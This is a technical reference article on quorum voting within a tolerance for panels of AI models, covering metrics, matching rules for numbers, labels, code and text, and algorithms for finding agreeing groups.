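# Quorum Consensus Among AI Models Within a Tolerance

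## What a quorum with a tolerance is, and where the idea comes from

Quorum consensus within a tolerance is a rule for deciding whether to accept an answer from AI models when nobody has the correct answer to check it against. A program called the coordinator asks several models the same question and returns a result only if enough of their answers are close enough together. Otherwise it abstains, meaning it returns no result. Engineers have developed such rules since the 1970s for software where one undetected mistake could be dangerous, and volunteer-computing projects later used them to check results from strangers' home computers.

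The rule relies on questions usually having many wrong answers and few right ones. If the models make their mistakes independently, the wrong answers scatter and the right ones fall close together, so a cluster is evidence that its answers are right. The evidence is weaker when there are few possible answers. *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) describes the extreme case, in which a question has only two possible answers and all the wrong answers therefore agree. The evidence also fails when there is a shared error, meaning that several models make the same mistake for the same reason.

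### The procedure

The panel is the n models that the coordinator asks. The quorum, k, is the smallest number of them that must agree, and k divided by n is the agreement fraction. The tolerance, ε, is the largest difference at which two outputs still count as agreeing. Once these are set, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The coordinator sends the question to every member of the panel. No member sees another's answer.
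2. It collects outputs until all have arrived or a deadline passes.
3. It compares the outputs with one another and notes which pairs differ by no more than ε.
4. It looks for an agreeing group (a set of outputs that it treats as the same answer) with at least k members.
5. If it finds one, it emits a value taken from that group. If not, it abstains.

Suppose three models estimate some quantity and return 41.2, 41.5 and 57.0, with a quorum of k = 2 and a tolerance of ε = 0.5. The first two outputs differ by 0.3, while 57.0 is more than 15 away from both. The coordinator therefore drops 57.0 and emits 41.2, 41.5 or their midpoint, depending on a convention the operator chose beforehand. Raising k to 3 or lowering ε to 0.2 would leave it with no result. With ε = 16, all three outputs would agree, and a coordinator that emits the group's mean would return 46.6, which is more than 5 away from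 every model's output.

A quorum also needs a rule for missing outputs. Suppose three members of a panel of five time out and the other two agree. If k is 3, the coordinator abstains. If it instead measures agreement as a share of the answers that arrived, it finds 100% agreement from only two models. *Transect* (2026), which describes a tool for labelling records of AI agents at work, measures agreement over usable votes in this way, and warns that a single usable vote is no evidence of agreement. Counting k against the whole panel avoids the problem, but the coordinator then abstains more often when models are slow or fail.

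### Three results and the rates that count them

Each question ends in a correct emission, a wrong emission or an abstention. In the example, the emitted result is correct if the true value is 41.4. If the true value is 57.0, the result is wrong, because two models made the same error and outvoted the one that was right. The coordinator cannot distinguish these two cases, so measuring the rule requires a set of questions with known answers.

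In *Voting with Dynamic Threshold Values for Real-Time Fault Tolerant Control Systems*, Latif-Shabgahi, Tokhi and Taghvaei (2005) used the same three categories to test voting programs for control systems. They took a known number, added random errors to copies of it, passed the copies to the voter and repeated this 10,000 times. An output counted as correct if it fell within an "accuracy threshold" of the known number. In these tests, that threshold had the same value as ε, which is used only to compare outputs with each other. They call a disagreement benign because the voter then outputs a default value that moves the system toward a safe state, but the label fits only systems that have such a state.

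Over N questions, let C be the number of correct emissions and W the number of wrong ones. The remaining N − C − W are abstentions. Then:

- coverage = (C + W) / N, the share of all questions for which the coordinator emits a result;
- precision = C / (C + W), the share of emitted results that are correct;
- false acceptance rate = W / N, the share of all questions for which it emits a wrong result. This equals coverage × (1 − precision).

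Other fields have their own names for these quantities. Latif-Shabgahi and colleagues call 1 minus the false acceptance rate a voter's "safety" and C / N its "reliability". Selective prediction, a branch of machine learning, studies systems that may decline to answer. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definitions, in which a classifier f produces an answer, a selector g decides whether to release it, and the selective risk is the average loss over released answers. A quorum is one way to build g. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, selective risk is 1 minus precision.

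*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports coverage and accuracy for a panel of four models from different families on several benchmarks, including OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. The table below shows how the rates relate. Its last three columns follow from the reported figures by multiplication and subtraction.

| Rule | Coverage | Precision | Correct emissions | Wrong emissions | Abstentions |
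|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every question | 100% | 73.4% | 73.4% | 26.6% | 0% |
| At least 3 of 4 agree | 71.8% | 88.8% | 63.8% | 8.0% | 28.2% |
| All 4 agree | 53.4% | 92.5% | 49.4% | 4.0% | 46.6% |

Unanimity has the highest precision of the three rules, but it leaves nearly half the questions unanswered. The false acceptance rate is misleading on its own because a coordinator that never emits anything scores zero. Precision and the false acceptance rate each need to be reported with coverage.

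### Four methods that resemble it

"Majority voting" can mean two procedures. An absolute majority requires more than half the panel, so it is a quorum with k fixed at the first whole number above n/2. McAllister and colleagues describe this as the traditional setting in redundant software, where cost kept n at 3 in most cases. A plurality vote goes to the most frequent answer, however few votes it has. *ReviewMap* (2026), a scheme for classifying comments in peer reviews, uses plurality. Three open-weight models each label a comment three times, the most frequent label wins, and a tie between models goes to the first in a fixed order. A panel that splits three ways therefore still yields a label, though the scheme keeps the vote counts.

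Most of a quorum's value comes from its freedom to abstain. *VERDICT* (2026) reports on programs that turn drawings of molecules into machine-readable structures. When four of them had to answer for every image, the quorum's choice matched the true structure exactly in 74.5% of cases, compared with 70.7% for the strongest single program. Across four sets of real documents, the difference ranged from a loss of 0.6 percentage points to a gain of 3.4. A small difference is about what one should expect, because a panel forced to choose can only pick among answers its members have already given.

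Averaging does not check whether outputs agree, so one wild output shifts the result without any warning to the user. For example, the mean of 41.2, 41.5 and 57.0 is 46.6. In the tests by Latif-Shabgahi and colleagues, the weighted-average voter could not, by design, produce a disagreement result. A coordinator may still average inside an agreeing group, where ε limits how far apart the values can be.

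In a debate, models read each other's answers and revise their own. *A Hashgraph-Inspired Consensus Mechanism for Reliable Multi-Model Reasoning* (2025) proposes a version in which models share their answers, vote on them and refine them until they converge. Agreement reached this way is weaker evidence than agreement between models that never saw each other's work, because a persuasive mistake can spread. Under the plain quorum rule, each model answers only once and without seeing the other answers.

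In computing, the word "consensus" comes from the problem of distributed consensus, in which a group of machines must settle on one value by exchanging messages, even though some of them may fail or lie and no trusted coordinator counts the votes. The quorum rule has a trusted coordinator, and the models do not have to agree, because their disagreement is also useful information. Language models seem to be poor at the harder task of distributed consensus. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) ran hundreds of simulations in which groups of agents built on language models tried to agree on a number. The agents had no stake in which number won, but they did not reliably reach a valid agreement, even when none of them was hostile.

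### From redundant programs to panels of models

Hardware designers had long guarded against faults by running three copies of a module and voting on the outputs. Copying does not protect against software bugs, because every copy contains the same ones. In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced N-version programming, building on a suggestion Elmendorf made in 1972. In this method, several teams each write a program from the same specification, without contact with each other and using different algorithms and programming languages. The specification also states at which points the versions must provide results for comparison and which algorithm compares them. Chen and Avizienis conjectured that independent work would make identical faults much rarer, but later experiments cast serious doubt on this.

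McAllister and colleagues wrote the rule in general form as an m-of-n system, where the "agreement number" m is the quorum (k in the notation above). They also insisted on distinguishing agreement between versions from correctness, whereas earlier reliability models had treated agreement as proof of correctness.

Designers added a tolerance to voting because correct numerical outputs can differ slightly. Two correct programs that do the same arithmetic in a different order can round differently, and two working sensors seldom give the same reading to the last digit. If a vote requires exact matches, it treats these outputs as disagreeing even though neither is faulty. Inexact voting avoids this by accepting outputs as matching if they differ by less than a threshold. Latif-Shabgahi and colleagues trace the inexact versions of majority and plurality voting to work by Lorczak and colleagues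 in 1989, and note that designers set the threshold by rule of thumb because they have no analytical method for it.

Volunteer computing used both settings on a very large scale. *BOINC* (2019) describes the software behind many of these projects, which split a large calculation among home computers. The server sends each job to two unrelated machines and keeps issuing copies until it has "a quorum of consistent instances" or reaches a limit. Each project supplies its own function to decide whether two results are equivalent. *SETI@home* (2025) explains that the project's function allowed some numerical variation because processors and mathematical libraries differ in the last bits of a calculation, and the differences build up.

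Einstein@Home, which searches for gravitational waves and pulsars, is a clear example of the full rule. According to *The Einstein@Home search for periodic gravitational waves in LIGO S4 data* (2008), the project divided its search into 6,731,410 tasks and collected three results for each. A validator compared every pair of result files and required the key statistic for each candidate signal to agree within 1%. If the three results failed this check, the server sent out more copies of the task. *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013) adds that the project cut its quorum from three to two after the first year, required the matching results to come from different volunteers, and typically set a deadline of two weeks. The design treats every machine as unreliable and possibly malicious, except the project's own servers, which act as the trusted coordinator.

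A panel of AI models differs greatly from that setting. Volunteers' machines run the same calculation on the same data, so correct results differ only by rounding, and most errors are isolated, caused by an overheated processor or a cheating volunteer. AI models may phrase a correct answer in many ways, and several models can make the same mistake.

With language models, voting first became common in a form that needs only one model. In self-consistency, a program samples the same model several times on one question and keeps the most frequent final answer. This catches occasional mistakes but not those the model makes every time. For example, *VERDICT* found that, among its molecule readers, the program that most often reproduced its own output was the one whose repetition carried the least information about correctness. A panel of different models is an attempt to avoid this problem. *Transect*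 keeps repeated calls to one model separate from votes between models and does not let a user combine them, whereas *ReviewMap* votes first within each model and then between models.

### Present uses with AI models

*Multi-Model Decision-Maker*, an entry in a catalogue of design patterns from CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, recommends giving the same task to different models. The final result can then be the majority decision, a result accepted only if all the outputs are identical, or the choice of a person who reviews them. Accepting only identical results is a quorum with k = n and no tolerance. The known uses listed in the entry are less relevant here because they are mostly ordinary ensembles, such as Scikit-learn's tools for combining several learning algorithms into one predictor.

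Automated Reasoning checks, a live service that tests text from AI models against an organisation's written policies, comes close to a true quorum. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) dates its general release to 6 August 2025. Several language models translate the text into formal logic, and the service returns a finding only where a significant share of them agree on the translation. The user sets a confidence threshold, and the service marks content below it TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS instead of giving a verdict of valid or invalid, according to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*.

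Other operators have models vote only where a mistake would have serious consequences. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) describes a project to improve how a production search system ranks results. GPT-5.2, Gemini Pro 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 vote independently on which idea to try next and whether to keep a change to the code, and a human scientist settles disagreements about direction. A single model writes the code and reads the logs, because using three would be wasteful. The votes carry equal weight, which makes sense only while the three models have similar ability, and the paper acknowledges that this assumption is specific to the time of the experiments.

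In content moderation, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compares a three-way majority vote of language models with a single review by a trained professional, using expert judgments as the correct answers. On F1, a score that combines precision with the share of violations found, the vote came within 1.8 points of the human reviewer in one policy area and 0.6 in another. Three human reviewers voting together beat the single reviewer by 3.4 and 2.7 points, so the single review was not a demanding standard. A three-way vote between two labels always produces a majority, so there are no abstentions unless someone adds that option.

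Google's *Framework for Multi-AI Orchestration via Task Arbitrage and Byzantine Consensus* (2026) is a defensive publication, a document released so that nobody else can patent the idea. It describes a coordinator that sends high-risk tasks to several diverse models in parallel and may pass conflicting outputs to a "cognitive debate" judged by another model. The title borrows from distributed consensus, although an orchestrator node directs the work. The abstract gives neither a quorum size nor a tolerance. As their operators describe them, these AI systems all match labels, choices or logical formulas, rather than comparing numbers within a stated margin as Einstein@Home did. For a label, the tolerance is in effect zero.

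## When two model outputs count as agreeing

Most of the design work in a quorum goes into how the coordinator compares pairs of outputs. The comparison uses a distance function d, and two outputs x and y agree if d(x, y) ≤ ε. For numbers, d can be plain subtraction. *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* (2015) describes the "voting farm", a tool from the late 1990s that accepts objects of any kind and passes each pair to a distance function. Users pick a ready-made function or write their own, and a custom one can treat two objects as equivalent even if their bits differ. The user has to supply a function without bugs, because a faulty comparison affects every vote and adding models to the panel does not fix it.

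### Numbers

A tolerance on numbers can take four forms:

- absolute: |x − y| ≤ ε_abs
- relative: |x − y| ≤ ε_rel × max(|x|, |y|)
- combined: |x − y| ≤ max(ε_abs, ε_rel × max(|x|, |y|))
- logarithmic: |ln x − ln y| ≤ ε_log, for positive numbers only

The table applies each form to the same five pairs. The settings are ordinary ones, chosen for illustration.

| Pair | Absolute, 0.5 | Relative, 1% | Combined, 0.01 and 1% | Logarithmic, ln 2 |
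|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41.2 and 41.5 | agree | agree | agree | agree |
| 2,000,000 and 2,000,300 | differ | agree | agree | agree |
| 0.001 and 0.4 | agree | differ | differ | differ |
| 0 and 0.000001 | agree | differ | agree | undefined |
| 300 and 500 | differ | differ | differ | agree |

An absolute tolerance suits quantities whose errors are the same size at every value, such as readings from one thermometer. It fails when values span orders of magnitude. A tolerance of 0.5 counts 2,000,000 and 2,000,300 as disagreeing but 0.001 and 0.4 as agreeing, although 0.4 is 400 times 0.001.

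A relative tolerance handles both of those pairs correctly but fails near zero. If one output is 0, the difference is always 100% of the larger number, so only another 0 can agree with it. The combined form also ignores differences below a fixed size, but the operator has to know what size is negligible for the quantity in question. Some programmers write the relative test to divide by the first number instead of the larger one, which can make the result depend on which model answered first. The numbers 100 and 110 differ by 10% of 100 but 9.1% of 110, so with a tolerance of 9.5% they would agree only if 110 came first.

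The logarithmic form compares ratios. Setting ε_log to ln 2 accepts any two positive numbers within a factor of two of each other. A relative tolerance of 1 − e^(−ε_log), which is 50% in this case, accepts exactly the same pairs of positive numbers. The advantage of the logarithmic form is mostly convenience, since "within a factor of ten" is easier to reason about for rough estimates than "within 90%".

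None of the four forms can correct for mismatched units. *LLMs as a Jury* includes a chemistry question on which all four models in its panel answered 1900 kJ/mol, while the reference answer was 11.44 kJ/g. These are the same quantity expressed per mole and per gram, but the bare numbers differ by a factor of 166. Converting one to the other requires the molar mass of the substance, so a fixed table of conversion factors would not help. Relative tolerances also depend on where a scale's zero is. The temperatures 1 °C and 2 °C differ by 50% of the larger, but in kelvin they are 274.15 and 275.15 and differ by 0.4%. The coordinator therefore has to specify the unit in the question or convert every answer to the same unit before comparing them.

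### Vectors, sets and lists

When outputs x and y have several components, the coordinator can set a tolerance for each one, |x_i − y_i| ≤ ε_i for every i, or limit the total distance, √(Σ(x_i − y_i)²) ≤ ε. Two vectors of 100 components that differ by 0.5 in every component pass a per-component tolerance of 1, but their total distance is 5. A total tolerance of 5 would accept them, but it would also accept any pair that matches in 99 components and differs by 5 in the other. If the components have different units, such as metres and degrees, the coordinator also needs to rescale them before computing a total distance.

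The per-component test is safer where one component can do harm by itself. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used AI coding agents to repeat a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program. Each program returns 241 yes-or-no values, including the decision to launch. The researchers counted a program as failing on an input if any of the 241 values differed from a reference program's. A rule that let 1% of the values differ could count two programs as agreeing even when they gave opposite answers about launching.

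For sets, exact equality is often too strict. In *Diverse by Reasoning*, Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked panels of models to forecast events, and some questions had several right options. They score two sets A and B by F1 = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), and score ranked lists with a similar measure that also accounts for order. Their method needs no cut-off because it picks the answer with the highest average similarity to the others. A quorum needs a cut-off, and F1 can make it hard to choose one. The sets {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} score 0.67, and so do {a} and {a, b}. In the first pair, each model lists an item the other lacks, while in the second, one model lists fewer items. An operator who wants to accept the second kind of difference but reject the first needs a different measure.

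### Labels and structured records

For labels and records, the coordinator usually converts each output to a canonical form, so that outputs with the same meaning become the same string, and then tests for exact equality. Without this conversion, equivalent outputs could be counted as different. For example, CCO and OCC both stand for ethanol in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. *VERDICT* therefore converts each program's SMILES string to an InChIKey, an identifier computed from the molecule's structure, and counts votes for each identifier.

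The conversion has to keep every distinction that matters to the user. The InChIKeys in *VERDICT* preserve stereochemistry, the arrangement of atoms in space, because otherwise two mirror-image molecules would count as the same answer. The conversion also has to handle unexpected formats. *LLMs as a Jury* found that on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, all four models seemed to give the same wrong answer in six of 198 cases. Two of those six answers were actually right. In one, the models had written "1, 2, and 4" where the reference had "1, 2, 4". In the other, they had put two pH values in a sentence instead of separating them with a semicolon. The comparison software had marked both as wrong, which raised the measured rate of unanimous error from 2% to 3%.

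Comparing records requires a rule for each field. A coordinator that compares data extracted from invoices might convert all dates to one format, allow a cent of difference in the total and require account numbers to match exactly. Even with sensible rules, long records often fail to match in full. If two models match on each field 98% of the time, independently of the other fields, they match on all 20 fields of a record only 67% of the time.

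With canonical forms, if x matches y and y matches z, then x matches z. Kim, Vouk and McAllister (1998) warn that comparisons based on a fixed tolerance may break this rule. Rounding gives numbers a canonical form, but it can separate close values and match values that are further apart. To the nearest whole number, 41.49 and 41.51 become 41 and 42, while 40.51 and 41.49 both become 41.

### What a looser matching rule let in

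Sometimes an output has no canonical form, and the designer must decide what to do with it. *VERDICT* tested two policies on 29,764 images cut from open-access chemistry papers, with four programs reading each image. Under the strict policy, the coordinator discarded any output from which the software could not compute an InChIKey. Under the looser one, the coordinator used a standardised SMILES string instead and let the output vote.

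The looser policy raised the number of images on which at least two programs agreed from 6,881 to 9,074, a gain of 32%, but none of the 2,193 extra agreements was on a complete molecule. All were on fragments or generic structures, in which a placeholder stands for an unspecified atom or group. Each had exactly two votes out of four, and the number of images with three or more votes stayed at 3,215.

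A likely reason is that fragments have little room to differ. If two programs fail to read a drawing and each returns a small piece with a placeholder attached, they can easily return the same piece. This is the same problem as with small output spaces, except that here the space shrinks only when the programs fail. An operator watching only coverage would have seen it rise from 23.1% to 30.5% and concluded that the change had worked.

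*VERDICT* removes these cases with a filter that rejects any structure with a placeholder atom or fewer than six non-hydrogen atoms. After filtering, both policies yield the same 6,320 labels. Strict matching had already excluded most of the structures the filter rejects, but the filter still removes 561 of the strict policy's agreements, 118 of which had at least three votes.

### Empty and degenerate outputs

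Models that fail tend to return the same output. Two models that time out may both return an empty string, and two that refuse a question may both return "N/A" or a default value of 0. A comparison function will find these outputs equal, and a quorum of two will then accept the failure as an answer. The coordinator has to recognise such outputs and treat them as missing before it makes any comparison.

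A filter written in advance will miss some bad outputs. A chemist who checked a sample of the labels from *VERDICT* found outputs that repeated one tiny component many times. They passed the filter because they were valid SMILES, had no placeholders and were long enough, through repetition, to meet the minimum size. A search of the 6,320 labels found 20 such outputs, each with only two votes. The corrected filter rejects any output with three or more copies of the same disconnected component.

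Failed conversions can also cause errors in later steps. In an earlier version of the *VERDICT* database, which used 10,896 unfiltered labels, invalid identifiers merged unrelated images into shared records. The final release uses 6,146 labels and also excludes molecules from the evaluation set. It has fewer records from the same 100 articles, but the number of distinct molecules rose from 1,698 to 2,552. If failed outputs all receive the same placeholder identifier, they will match one another, so a failed conversion should produce a value that matches nothing, including itself.

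Filtering also changes how much each of the four programs on the panel contributes, and often leaves only two with usable votes to compare. MolScribe returned a readable string for 93.0% of the images, the highest rate on the panel, but a usable vote for only 39.1%. DECIMER returned a readable string for 81.0% and a usable vote for 60.0%.

With language models, "none" is sometimes the right answer. A question may have no solution or rest on a false premise, and if two models both report this, they agree. The prompt can define one code for "no such value exists" and another for "I could not determine it", so that only the second counts as missing.

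### Programs

If the models write code, comparing the text doesn't help much because two programs that do the same job may not share a single line. The coordinator can instead run both on the same inputs and compare what they return. *LLMs as a Jury* did this with an average of 24.5 inputs per problem on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short programming problems. Programs counted as agreeing if all their outputs were identical. On the 147 problems where the whole panel agreed, the chosen program passed separate tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% on the 17 problems where the panel split.

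This kind of agreement covers only the inputs the coordinator tried. If two programs differ on a fraction q of all inputs, then m random inputs expose the difference with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m. The fraction q can be small. In the study by Ron and colleagues, each of the 48 programs had passed 200 random tests before the main trial. On a million further inputs, 27 never failed, 18 failed between 100 and 1,000 times, and the worst failed 10,469 times. For two programs that differ on 400 inputs in a million, 25 random inputs would expose the difference 1% of the time and 200 inputs 8% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 7,500 inputs. Hand-picked edge cases expose differences more often than random inputs, because bugs cluster at boundaries, but someone has to guess where the boundaries are.

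The programs' outputs need their own comparison rule, with a tolerance if the outputs are floating-point numbers. Crashes should count as missing outputs, because otherwise two programs that crash on every input would appear to agree on all of them.

### Free text

It is usually best to avoid comparing free text. *LLMs as a Jury* prompts every model to end with a line headed "FINAL ANSWER" and compares only that line. Amazon's policy checker goes further and has its models translate text into formal logic, which has stricter rules about what counts as the same statement. For tasks where free text is unavoidable, such as summaries or explanations, the coordinator needs either a similarity score or a model that judges equivalence.

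The simplest similarity scores count shared words. One such score, F1 on the sets of words, gives 0.91 for "the patient should take the drug" and "the patient should not take the drug", although they are opposites. It gives 0 for the paraphrases "Stop the medicine" and "discontinue treatment". Another method uses a language model to convert each text to a vector, called an embedding, and compares the two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. Embeddings pick up many paraphrases that word counts miss, but a single "not" or a changed digit may reverse the meaning of a sentence while barely changing its vector. The operator also still has to choose a cut-off on a scale with no natural units.

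A judge model reads both answers and decides whether they mean the same thing. It can detect a "not" that reverses an answer's meaning, and its prompt can specify which differences matter for the task. But it adds its own mistakes to the panel's. If it splits two answers that mean the same thing, the coordinator may abstain unnecessarily. Merging two answers that differ is worse, because the coordinator may then find a quorum where none exists and emit a wrong answer.

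False merges also become more likely as the panel grows, because n models produce n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose the judge wrongly merges 5% of differing pairs, independently of one another, and the quorum is two. If three models give three different answers, the chance of at least one false merge among the three pairs is 14%. With five models and five different answers, there are ten pairs and the chance is 40%. A higher quorum helps, since the judge would then have to make several matching mistakes. The judge's errors are unlikely to be independent, however, because a judge that overlooks a detail in one pair will probably overlook it in the next. It may also share blind spots with the panel, especially if it comes from the same family as a panel member.

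An operator can test the judge directly on a few hundred pairs of answers that people have marked as equivalent or not, including many near misses. Each pair should go to the judge in both orders to check that the verdict stays the same.

### The consistent comparison problem

Even a faultless comparison of final outputs can fail, because a small, harmless difference early in a calculation may become a large one by the end. In *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) traced this problem to the way programs often compare a calculated number with a threshold to choose between two paths. Two correct programs that round differently can get values on opposite sides of the threshold and so take different paths. Brilliant and colleagues showed that no one can guarantee consistent results in this situation, so a system may fail to reach consensus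 even when none of its programs is at fault. The textbook *Software Fault Tolerance Techniques and Implementation* treats this as a fundamental limit on using voting to detect errors.

Suppose two models read a set of soil measurements and recommend an amount of fertiliser. The rule is to apply 120 kg per hectare if the soil contains less than 40 mg of nitrogen per kilogram, and none otherwise. One model estimates 39.9 mg and the other 40.1 mg. Both estimates are very accurate, but the recommendations are 120 kg and 0. They would count as agreeing only if the tolerance on the output were at least 120 kg, but then every possible pair of recommendations would agree and the comparison would test nothing.

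The problem is rare in ordinary software because rounding errors are tiny. It should be much more common with AI models, whose estimates can differ by far more. If nitrogen levels are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and two models typically differ by 0.2, the threshold falls between their estimates on about 0.2% of questions. If they typically differ by 4, this happens on about 4% of questions. Each additional threshold in the rule adds more such questions.

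Having the models return the nitrogen level and the coordinator apply the threshold removes the disagreement but does not make the decision more reliable. With a tolerance of 0.5, the estimates 39.9 and 40.1 agree, so the coordinator applies the rule once, to their midpoint of 40.0, and recommends no fertiliser. If the true level is 39.95, the right recommendation was 120 kg. The coordinator has then given a wrong answer, whereas it would have abstained if it had compared the models' final outputs.

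A better version compares the intermediate values and then checks whether they all fall on the same side of the threshold. Estimates of 39.9 and 40.1 fall on opposite sides, so the coordinator still abstains, but the comparison shows that the models agree about the soil and that the case is borderline. A person can settle that quickly, or choose the recommendation that would do less harm if wrong. Estimates of 25 and 55 would have led to the same two recommendations, but would have meant that at least one model had misread the data.

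The same approach works for labels that stand for a hidden scale. If one model labels a comment "acceptable" and another labels it "abusive", their assessments may still be nearly the same. Asking each model for a score from 0 to 100 would show this, provided both use the scale in the same way.

The remedy depends on the models having an intermediate value in common. Programs that follow different methods may never calculate the same quantity, and making them do so gives up some of the independence that justified using several. Building a tolerance into the threshold test does not help either. Ron and colleagues gave every coding agent the same function for comparing numbers, which treats two numbers as equal if their relative difference is small enough. One condition in the specification is that an angle must be less than a limit slightly below 180 degrees. A program can test the angle itself,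 or it can subtract the angle from 360 degrees and test whether the result exceeds a limit slightly above 180 degrees. The two tests are equivalent in exact arithmetic.

Two algebraically equivalent tests can give different results under a relative tolerance, because the same percentage of a larger number is a wider margin. For example, a program might check whether an angle of 2.969 radians is smaller than a limit of 3.000, with an exaggerated tolerance of 1%. The first test compares these numbers directly. Their difference of 0.031 exceeds the margin of 0.030, so the angle counts as smaller than the limit. The second test adds 0.314 to both numbers, giving 3.283 and 3.314. The difference is still 0.031, but the margin is now about 0.033, so the numbers count as equal and the condition fails. Programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro used the second test and the reference program used the first.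 Ron and colleagues recorded the mismatches as failures, although they consider the specification ambiguous about which test to use.

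## Finding a group that agrees and choosing the value to emit

After comparing every pair of outputs, the coordinator still has to find a group that agrees. With canonical forms, it only has to count identical strings. This is harder with a tolerance because agreement within a tolerance is not transitive. If x is within ε of y and y is within ε of z, x and z can be as much as 2ε apart.

Suppose five models return 100.0, 100.8, 101.6, 102.3 and 140.0, and ε is 1.0. Each of the first four outputs agrees only with its immediate neighbours, and 140.0 agrees with no other output. The size of the largest group then depends on how the designer defines a group.

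- Under an all-pairs rule, every member must agree with every other. The largest group has two members, and there are three such pairs.
- Under a centre rule, all members must lie within ε of one member. The largest group has three, either 100.0, 100.8 and 101.6 or 100.8, 101.6 and 102.3.
- Under a chain rule, two outputs belong together if a series of agreeing neighbours connects them. The largest group has four, from 100.0 to 102.3.

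With a quorum of 3, the coordinator abstains under the all-pairs rule and emits a result under the other two. An operator who reports only k and ε therefore has not fully specified the rule.

The definitions also allow different spreads within a group. Two members of an all-pairs group differ by at most ε, and two members of a centre group by at most 2ε. In a chain of m members, the ends can be (m − 1)ε apart. Only the all-pairs rule limits every difference to ε, so it is the natural default for numbers.

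Some voting programs deliberately treat two outputs as agreeing when a chain of agreements links them. *Application of majority voting and consensus voting algorithms in N-version software* (Tsarev, Durmuş and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that records the comparisons in an agreement matrix, a square table with a 1 wherever two outputs agree and a 0 elsewhere. If agreement in the table is not transitive, the method combines the table with itself, which adds a 1 for any two outputs that both agree with some third output, and repeats this until agreement is transitive.

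In Tsarev and colleagues' example, the outputs are 1.5531, 1.5533, 1.5544, 1.5546 and 1.5537, with a tolerance of 0.0005. No three of these all agree with one another. But 1.5533 agrees with both 1.5531 and 1.5537, so one round of combining joins those three into a majority, even though 1.5531 and 1.5537 differ by 0.0006. They say that the voter cannot decide without this step, but that holds only for voters that need the outputs to fall into separate groups. An all-pairs voter with a quorum of 3 needs only the original table to decide that it should abstain.

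Kim, Vouk and McAllister (1998) point out in *Fault-tolerant software voters based on fuzzy equivalence relations* that larger panels make the problem worse. Extra outputs tend to fill the gaps between existing ones, and under a chain rule they can link values that are far apart. With ε = 1, 21 outputs spaced evenly from 0 to 20 form a single chain. To address this, they use a fuzzy relation, which gives each pair a degree of agreement instead of a yes or no and is built to stay transitive. In their simulations it outperformed ordinary voting, provided some criteria were met.

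Chains are also risky when a judge model decides which texts match. Suppose two models give one answer and two give another, the quorum is four, and the judge independently mistakes each differing pair for a match 5% of the time. Under a chain rule, the two groups merge if the judge gets at least one of the four cross-pairs wrong, which has a 19% chance of happening. Under the all-pairs rule, they merge only if the judge gets all four wrong, which has a chance of about six in a million.

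### Searching among numbers

For single numbers, the coordinator can find the largest all-pairs group without examining every combination:

1. Sort the outputs from smallest to largest.
2. Place the left edge of a window of width ε on the smallest output and count the outputs inside.
3. Move the left edge to the next output, extend the right edge as far as ε allows, and count again.
4. After the last output, take the window with the highest count.

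This works because, in a sorted list, if the smallest and largest members of a group agree, all the members between them agree too. This also holds for a relative tolerance when all the numbers are positive.

To test for a quorum of k, the coordinator only needs to compare each output with the one k − 1 places further along the sorted list. In the example, a quorum of 2 gives differences of 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 37.7, so three pairs are within ε. A quorum of 3 gives differences of 1.6, 1.5 and 38.4, which all exceed ε. The sorted list also works for the other two definitions. A chain ends where the gap between neighbours exceeds ε, and a centre group contains every output within ε of a given output.

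Sorting takes on the order of n log n steps, and the window adds only about n more because neither edge moves backwards. *Exact Parallel Plurality Voting Algorithm for Totally Ordered Object Space Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Karimi, Zarafshan and colleagues, 2012) cuts the time for a sort-based vote on exact matches to about log n by using n / log n processors. That could matter for large networks of sensors, but a panel of five models has only ten pairs, and comparing them takes almost no computation compared with running the models.

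### Searching among vectors

The sliding window does not work for vectors because no ordering keeps all near neighbours next to each other. If each output is a dot and a line joins any two that agree, the largest all-pairs group is the largest set of dots that are all joined to each other. Finding it is called the maximum clique problem. For an arbitrary distance function, the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with n.

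The difficulty is mostly theoretical for a panel of models. Five outputs have 32 subsets and 25 outputs have about 34 million, which a computer can still check. The task is also easier when each component has its own tolerance. A group then passes if its spread in every component is within tolerance, so the coordinator can look for a box whose sides equal the tolerances and that holds enough outputs.

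For larger panels, the coordinator can use an approximation that takes less computation. It applies the centre rule with half the tolerance, counting how many outputs lie within ε/2 of each one. Any two members of such a group are within ε of each other, because both are within ε/2 of the centre. This guarantee requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, which some similarity scores do not. The approximation also causes some extra abstentions because it can miss outputs that agree. For example, two outputs 0.8 apart agree when ε is 1, but neither lies within 0.5 of the other.

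### Outputs that come as intervals

A model can return a range instead of a single number. The standard way to combine ranges is Marzullo's algorithm, which Keith Marzullo devised in 1984 for estimating the time from several unreliable clocks. It finds the values that the largest number of intervals contain:

1. List the endpoints of all the intervals and sort them, with starts before ends where two are equal.
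2. Go through the list with a counter that begins at 0, adding 1 at each start and subtracting 1 at each end.
3. Return the stretch where the counter is highest.

If five models return 10–16, 12–18, 14–20, 15–22 and 30–35, the counter reaches 4 at 15 and drops back to 3 at 16. The result is 15–16, which lies within four of the five models' ranges.

The search for single numbers is a special case of the search for intervals. If each output x becomes the interval from x − ε/2 to x + ε/2, two intervals overlap exactly when their outputs differ by no more than ε. If every two intervals in a group overlap, the whole group shares a point. The largest number of intervals that share a point is therefore the size of the largest group in which every two outputs differ by no more than ε.

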